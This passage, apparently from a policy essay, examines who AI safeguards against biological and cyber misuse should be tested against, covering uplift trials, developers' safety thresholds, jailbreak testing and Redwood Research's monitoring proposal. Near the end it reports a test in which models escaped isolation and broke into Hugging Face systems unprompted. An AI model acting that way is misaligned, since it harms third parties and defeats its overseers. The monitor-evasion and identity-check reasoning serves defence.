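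A trial on computers gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and programming problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. On three of the four sets that experts had also attempted, novices with AI did better than the experts, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

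In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show that AI's inability to supply practical skill explains only part of the gap between the two trials. With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, they reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations from the Active Site trial. One core task began with choosing materials and a method, which required no laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

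Some of the others followed bad advice from the AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, the AI's disappointing result in the trial was partly due to errors that newer models avoid.

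How long it takes to learn the practical skills is also in dispute. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people confuse basic techniques, which a novice can learn in weeks, with expert judgement, which takes years and which the simplest routes to harm may not require. The trial's results are compatible with this argument, because although most participants failed, they had at most 156 hours, or about four working weeks. A determined attacker could take much longer, but would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial provided.

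### Novices or trained people

The argument for worrying most about novices is that there are many of them. Righetti divides potential lone attackers into three groups and estimates how many could make a virus and how many of those would try. The scenario with AI assumes a future model that lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps people plan an attack. The last column is the product of the central estimates and does not account for people the authorities would stop.

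| Group | People | Able to make a virus, without and with AI | Of those able, would try each year (per million), without and with AI | Expected attempts a year by people who are able, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.009, 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.006, 0.132 |
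| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.002, 0.040 |

AI doubles the expected number of attempts by biologists with doctorates, but their share of all expected attempts falls from just over half to less than a tenth. Nearly all the added danger comes from people with less training.

These numbers follow from Righetti's assumption that AI helps graduates far more than it helps biologists, relative to what each group could already do. The Active Site trial found no such help from 2025 models. But MCNAIR, reviewing Anthropic's more recent risk assessment, notes that the company already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons.

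People who worry more about trained users reply that those users will benefit first. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong. If so, a developer who waits for novices to succeed in a trial will notice the danger late. In tests run by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists planned laboratory work on paper. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary, reports that their plans averaged 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6, and that nobody produced a complete plan. The newer model therefore helped trained people more than the older one did, but the tests had no group of novices, so we can't tell from them who gains most.

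Past cases also give this side some support. Seiichi Endo, who had scientific training, led Aum's biological work, and the FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons (its own account is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026)). *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the five cases involved researchers who wanted help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence of research linked to hostile states, not of an imminent attack, and said that intent was hard to judge.

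Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* offers a way to reconcile the two views. In their mathematical model, an attacker must complete a series of steps, and more powerful attackers are rarer but likelier to complete each one. For example, 1,000 weak attackers might each have a 30% chance of completing any step, while one strong attacker has a 90% chance. In a ten-step attack, the strong attacker can expect about 59 times as many successes as all the weak ones combined, but in a three-step attack, the weak attackers together can expect about 37 times as many as the strong one.

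Trained people and states are the greater danger as long as making a weapon takes many difficult steps, but that may change quickly if AI removes some of those steps. Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, whose main worry was that AI would lower the barrier for both less-skilled attackers and states. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies and others focus too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups. Their complaint is justified on the evidence so far, because the known cases mostly involve trained people, and a trial that includes only novices leaves them out.

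### Whether an imagined catastrophe can justify any restriction

If expected harm is probability multiplied by damage, anyone who wants a stricter rule can make a risk look intolerable by imagining a large enough disaster. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people is an expected loss of 1,000 lives.

Imagining larger disasters greatly raises the estimate of expected harm only if their probability falls slowly enough with size. In a Pareto distribution with exponent a, disasters ten times as large are 10^a times rarer, so each tenfold increase in size adds 10^(1 − a) times as much expected harm as the one before. If a is 1.5, each increase adds about a third as much as the last, and larger disasters soon make little difference to the total. If a is 0.7, each adds twice as much, and the total depends almost entirely on the largest disaster the assessor is willing to imagine.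 A credible estimate therefore needs a justified upper limit on the damage, as well as a probability that falls as the imagined disaster grows.

Past warnings are a reason for caution. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attack, several senior politicians and academics predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared followed. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of some attack with such weapons in the next five years at 50%.

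The usual reply is partly right that the absence of an unprecedented event proves little, because there is no record from which to work out how often it happens. No lone attacker has started an epidemic in the 31 years since the Tokyo attack. That is good evidence against a yearly risk as high as 10%, which would give only about a 4% chance of such a long quiet period. But the chance would be 95% at a yearly risk of 0.15% and 73% at 1%, so the record is little help in distinguishing between those two risks. These are Righetti's central estimates without AI and with the future model, and the range for the second runs from 0.15% to 13%.

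Although there is no record of the whole event, researchers can measure parts of it, such as how many novices complete a laboratory task, and a surprising result should change the estimate. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records, to predict the Active Site results before they came out. The median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%.

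The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, killing at least 100,000 people or doing $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results. They said they would raise it to about 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. These changes are small compared with their disagreement, since the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Laboratory trials can improve estimates of how much AI helps, but they don't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, so guesses about that remain largely unchecked.

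Even a huge expected loss justifies a restriction only if the restriction reduces it. By Righetti's central estimates, the future model would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. A restriction that prevented a tenth of them would save 1,200 lives a year on average, while one that attackers could avoid by using another model might save none. Either could also hinder researchers who develop vaccines, just as broad refusals hinder people who defend computer systems. An assessor who counts a small chance that AI helps start a pandemic should also count the chance that refusing those researchers prolongs a natural one.

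## Which attacker AI safeguards and capability thresholds should be tested against

Most large AI developers publish a policy describing which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of these policies, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, regulation in California, New York and the EU has built on them. Each capability threshold in these policies implies a threat model, because it depends on what someone could do with the AI's help.

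### The attackers in current policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one if a "well-resourced team" could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities.

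OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. At either level, OpenAI asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In August 2026, Constantin reported that a new version of the framework was coming (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and the EU code of July 2025.

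| Threshold or risk | Who gets help | To do what | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them | Filters, controls on trusted users' access, continual testing of safeguards, security against theft |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team with scientific training | Develop weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | Protection at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
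| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create known threats | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Create highly dangerous new threats | Safeguards during development too |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not specified | Overcome bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards before release |
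| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody, because the model can work alone | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause severe additional harm | A reviewed safety argument before release, and tighter security |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not specified | Cause severe additional harm through high-impact cyberattacks | A reviewed safety argument before release, and tighter security |
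| EU code, weapons and cyber | Malicious actors in general | Attack more easily or with greater effect | The developer assesses and reduces the risk, and reports to the EU's AI Office |

Most of the developers' weapons thresholds specify the attacker, while their cyber thresholds describe the attack. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the company covers cyberattacks in a separate framework it wrote for California's law.

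Leaving out the attacker has a drawback. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High cyber level vague and points out that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. For example, the extortionist who used Claude against 17 organisations still directed the operation but did far more work than one person normally could.

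The same critique described OpenAI's Critical cyber level as extremely high. A model reached that level less than a year and a half after OpenAI published it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the level. By 2 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached it, according to Kovacs's *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (2026).

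Anthropic's policy covers states most clearly in its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Above that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expects rather than on what current models can do. Its recommendation therefore implies that leading developers should already be preparing for attackers with a state's resources.

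But Anthropic does not promise to follow that recommendation if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. GovAI notes that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place.

The EU code leaves even more to the developer. It asks each developer to state which attackers its security measures should withstand and to set its own risk levels, so two developers can sign the code and prepare for different attackers.

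### Measuring what a model can do

Tests of a model's capabilities need several kinds of attacker, because those who can do the most with the model don't always gain the most from it. Suppose experts complete a task 90% of the time without AI and 92% with it, while novices go from 1% to 20%. A trial with only experts would show almost no uplift. Experts still need to be included, because a trial with only novices would miss a model that lets experts do something new but is too hard for novices to use.

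Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic once suggested in its policy using 1% of the model's training computation for this. In October 2024 it replaced such fixed figures with a requirement to match the effort that likely attackers would make. This is more realistic, but it makes the result depend on an estimate of the attackers. Testers who expect an amateur working for an afternoon may stop long before they find what a team could do in three months.

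If a developer plans to release a model for download, testers should assume a capable attacker with plenty of time, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs the model on its own computers can start with a narrower set of attackers and widen it later.

### Testing the safeguards

Developers need capable testers even when they are mainly worried about novices, because one expert can find a way around a safeguard that thousands of people then use. Anthropic recommends that safeguards at the lower weapons threshold should be hard to get round "reliably, sustainably", which is a stricter test than whether the average user gives up. At the higher threshold, it recommends that they should usually hold against well-resourced teams.

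Anthropic pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its safeguards, and hundreds have taken part. In February 2026 it set a goal of matching or beating their combined results with its own testing of its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system's results with those of programmes that tested its biological weapons filters from April to September.

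Anthropic aims in the longer term to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams. Beating hundreds of outside testers is good evidence about attackers of similar ability, but weaker evidence about a state, which may have more money and patience and no reason to report what it finds. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself.

Different safeguards for the same model may need to withstand different attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard at the time did not have to cover sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger from weapons at that level came from many people using an unprotected model, and that a widely usable way around the filters was more likely to lead to this than theft. On this view, the few employees who might be able to steal the model would add little risk. This reasoning is sound if a thief keeps the model private, but a thief who published it would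 permanently give everyone access to an unprotected copy.

Safeguard tests should also report how severe a failure is, because some failures let users do something slightly undesirable while others allow a wide range of dangerous uses. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale so that companies and governments can describe such failures consistently. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, the company also sorts cyber requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks. If a failure affects only monitored requests, the company may still notice what the user is doing.

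Developers can also state a safeguard's strength as the cost of defeating it. In tests reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), this cost varied more than a hundredfold between leading models.

### Why it can be worth stopping only amateurs

A safeguard that every expert can defeat may still prevent most of the harm a model would add. In the invented example above, a new model added $2.5 million a year of expected harm through amateurs and $1 million through experts. A safeguard that prevented 80% of the harm through amateurs and none of the harm through experts would prevent $2 million of the $3.5 million total.

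That saving lasts only while amateurs have no way around the safeguards. If an expert published one and the developer took a month to respond, the saving would fall to about $1.8 million. If the developer took six months, it would fall to $1 million. Half of the amateurs might also switch to an equally useful model, which would halve the remaining saving.

The safeguard would prevent far less if experts caused nearly all the added harm. If amateurs added $100,000 of harm and experts added $1 million, it would prevent only $80,000. It might then do more harm than good if it also stopped many security professionals from doing their jobs.

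Stopping amateurs also leaves a company's investigators with fewer suspicious accounts to check. Suppose there are 10,000 such accounts a year and the investigators can examine only 1,000. If a filter causes 9,000 amateurs to give up, the investigators can examine all the remaining accounts, including the experts'.

### Rescorla's case for tackling the harm instead

Eric Rescorla, an internet security specialist, thinks policymakers should expect much less from safeguards on AI models. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), he argues that stopping sophisticated users from misusing AI is impractical.

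Rescorla accepts that safeguards are "modestly effective" when a company runs the model itself, although attackers and defenders keep catching up with each other. Open-weight models are a bigger problem because users can run them without the developer's filters, versions without the built-in restrictions are already easy to find, and nobody can recall a model after its release. A well-funded attacker therefore needs no special knowledge of AI to get an unrestricted model, and loses only a little quality by using one.

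Rescorla concludes that governments should focus on what attackers do with the help they get. For weapons, that means controlling dangerous ingredients, watching for people who try to buy them, and checking orders for synthetic biological material. Rescorla cites an old experiment in which two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published sources. Getting the nuclear material would have been much harder, so keeping the design secret would have been a poor substitute for guarding it.

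The best objection is that delay can be valuable even when prevention is impossible. Rescorla himself says the best Chinese open-weight models have historically trailed the leading American ones by about six months to a year. Safeguards on the leading models could give defenders that much time to repair their systems. Rescorla also believes AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may do so for some time, which makes the extra months more useful.

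The argument is also about sophisticated users, so it does not show that safeguards fail against everyone else. Attackers were still mostly misusing commercial models in August 2026. But as open-weight models become better and easier to run, more amateurs will be able to use them instead, as Rescorla says well-funded attackers can, and safeguards on commercial models will prevent less misuse.

Controls on materials can stop a trained person who has an unrestricted model but no laboratory, though they may do little against a state with its own laboratories and suppliers.

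### Catching attackers who need many hours of help

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to safely use AI that may be untrustworthy, is more hopeful about models that companies run themselves. Its *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, argues that a company can prevent catastrophes even if users can sometimes get past a model's refusals.

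The proposal assumes that someone who wants to build a biological weapon would need to ask perhaps hundreds or thousands of questions. The company would keep detailed biology out of its main model and offer it through a separate service that costs, say, five times as much. Users would have to prove their identity, for instance with a passport. Several AI systems would check each conversation, and people would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone it caught and report them to the FBI.

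Such a monitor can miss nearly everything and still work. If it catches each dangerous question with probability q, the chance of catching someone who asks k of them is

1 − (1 − q)^k

In Redwood's example, staff read only the most suspicious 0.1% of questions, which gives them a 5% chance of catching any given dangerous question. Someone who needs answers to 100 dangerous questions would still have a 99.4% chance of getting caught before finishing. If customers sent a million questions a day, staff would have to read 1,000 of them.

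The plan works best against attackers who need the most help. Someone who needed 30 answers would get caught about 79% of the time, and someone who needed 10 would get caught about 40% of the time. Redwood thinks a few good answers probably wouldn't help much with a biological weapon, but acknowledges that people may disagree. An expert stuck on one step may need fewer answers than a novice, and so be less likely to get caught.

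The risk also depends on how many people try. If 200 attackers each had a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one did would be about 70%. Redwood suggests setting a limit in advance, such as three open FBI investigations, and requiring the company, once it reaches that limit, to shut down the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

The formula also holds only if the monitor's mistakes are independent. Suppose 1 attacker in 10 phrases every question in a way that the monitor never flags as dangerous. At least 10% of attackers would then get through, however many questions they asked. Redwood proposes combining several different checks and having biologists and AI specialists try to evade them. Those testers need to be at least as capable as the attackers, or the company will not discover that its monitor keeps making the same mistake.

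Developers already catch some suspicious users through monitoring. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports on the accounts that Anthropic closed in September. Nobody knows how many suspicious users the monitoring missed.

#### Monitoring for cyberattacks

Redwood expected cybercrime to need looser limits, because each request does less harm. Thousands of professional criminal hackers were already active at the time, and AI would mainly make their work cheaper. Redwood guessed that keeping harmful requests below 100,000 might keep the damage under $100 million, or about $1,000 per request.

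AI agents have made that kind of count a poor guide, because a single campaign can now involve hundreds of thousands of messages. More messages give a monitor more chances to notice an attack, but agents can finish the attack before anyone reads the warning. Redwood proposes automatically suspending users pending review, which seems essential when some intrusions take less than three hours.

Monitors also need to look for behaviour that distinguishes dangerous users. In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found that 80% had used the company's programming agent, so the choice of tool did little to separate dangerous users from the rest. Certain techniques for working inside a victim's network were three to five times as common among the highest-risk users as among all users. Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring to look for these techniques and is developing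 ways to recognise long chains of automated steps. A monitor that looked mainly for expertise would miss novices with dangerous requests and flag legitimate professionals.

According to the 2025 critique of OpenAI's framework, small-scale misuse is likely to come to light before large-scale misuse, and a company can then withdraw a model that it runs itself. This is plausible for fraud and extortion, where victims complain, but less reassuring for espionage, where the first successful attack may stay hidden for years.

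#### Privacy and cost

Redwood acknowledges that privacy could stop a company from monitoring its main service, and suggests that users should not expect their requests to powerful models to be private. Many businesses would refuse to send confidential work to a model on those terms. Anthropic has tried to accommodate them with a system that keeps no customer data but still checks automatically for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Automated checks may work without stored conversations, but human reviewers need them.

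Monitoring also uses computing power. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which would be a serious expense for a company with slim profits.

None of this helps with open-weight models. Redwood says those would need another approach, such as not publishing the most dangerous ones until better defences exist.

### Giving defenders access first

Security professionals often need the same help as attackers, so developers have begun to check who is asking. By October 2026, Anthropic's publicly available models blocked most cyber work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access with fewer restrictions for approved security professionals. In November, OpenAI introduced a model for finding and repairing software flaws. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the company's plans to offer it to more trusted defenders while blocking high-risk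 activity.

The relevant attacker here pretends to be a defender or takes over a real defender's account. Suppose 10,000 people apply, including 100 criminals or spies, and the checks reject 95% of the attackers and 2% of the honest applicants. The checks would admit five attackers and turn away 198 honest people. Those five are likely to be unusually capable, because they got past checks that stopped the other 95. A developer should therefore have skilled people test its identity checks, and should keep monitoring users after approving them.

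Besides letting professionals do their jobs, another argument for early access is timing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before the same abilities become widely available to attackers.

Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 271 flaws in its web browser, Firefox. Rescorla doubts that most organisations can find and repair their flaws before attackers with similar tools discover them, but notes that Mozilla is different because it had early access to the model. The example supports giving defenders a head start, at least if they have enough engineers to use it.

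The best objection comes from Anthropic (2026), which gave important organisations early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Six months later, Anthropic wrote that its partners had found many flaws but the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In November, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and 4,866 more reported to software maintainers, so by that count only about 4% had been fixed.

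How much a head start helps defenders depends on the attacker. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a program and engineers repair 100 a month, chosen at random. After six months, 400 flaws remain. A criminal with a ready-made exploit for one flaw would have a 60% chance of finding that flaw already repaired. But a spy who can search for new flaws needs to find only one of the remaining 400.

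Well-staffed organisations also benefit most from a head start. To reach others, Anthropic began offering regular free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help protect power, water and transport systems.

Fewer restrictions create a risk even when every user is honest. OpenAI describes an internal test in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolated environment and, without being told to, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set.

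### Deciding what to defend

An organisation with a limited security budget has to plan for the attackers who would want to harm it, whichever AI model they use. A small online shop should expect cheap automated attacks and can probably ignore elaborate state operations. An electricity company needs to prepare for both, because a rare act of sabotage could cost far more than years of ordinary crime.

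Threat models based on either the cheapest attack or the most capable attacker should assume that attackers can use an unrestricted model a few months behind the best ones. Safeguards on commercial models may reduce the number of attacks, but an organisation cannot rely on them to stop any particular attack.

Rescorla would direct public spending first to hospitals, transport, power and water, and to widely used open-source software that no large company supports. A flaw in such software can expose thousands of organisations to attacks by both amateurs and experts, so fixing it is worthwhile under almost any threat model.

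Some improvements also remove the need to guess which flaw an attacker will choose. Programs in older languages such as C often contain memory-handling errors, many of which newer languages such as Rust prevent. Rewriting large programs used to cost too much, but the developers of the tool Bun used Anthropic's Fable model to move it to Rust in less than two weeks.

Bun was not written in C, and its rewritten version may contain different mistakes because people cannot easily check so much new code. Rescorla considers it an open question whether large rewrites will make software safer. If they do, they would take a whole class of flaws away from every attacker, including those using models that no company can monitor.
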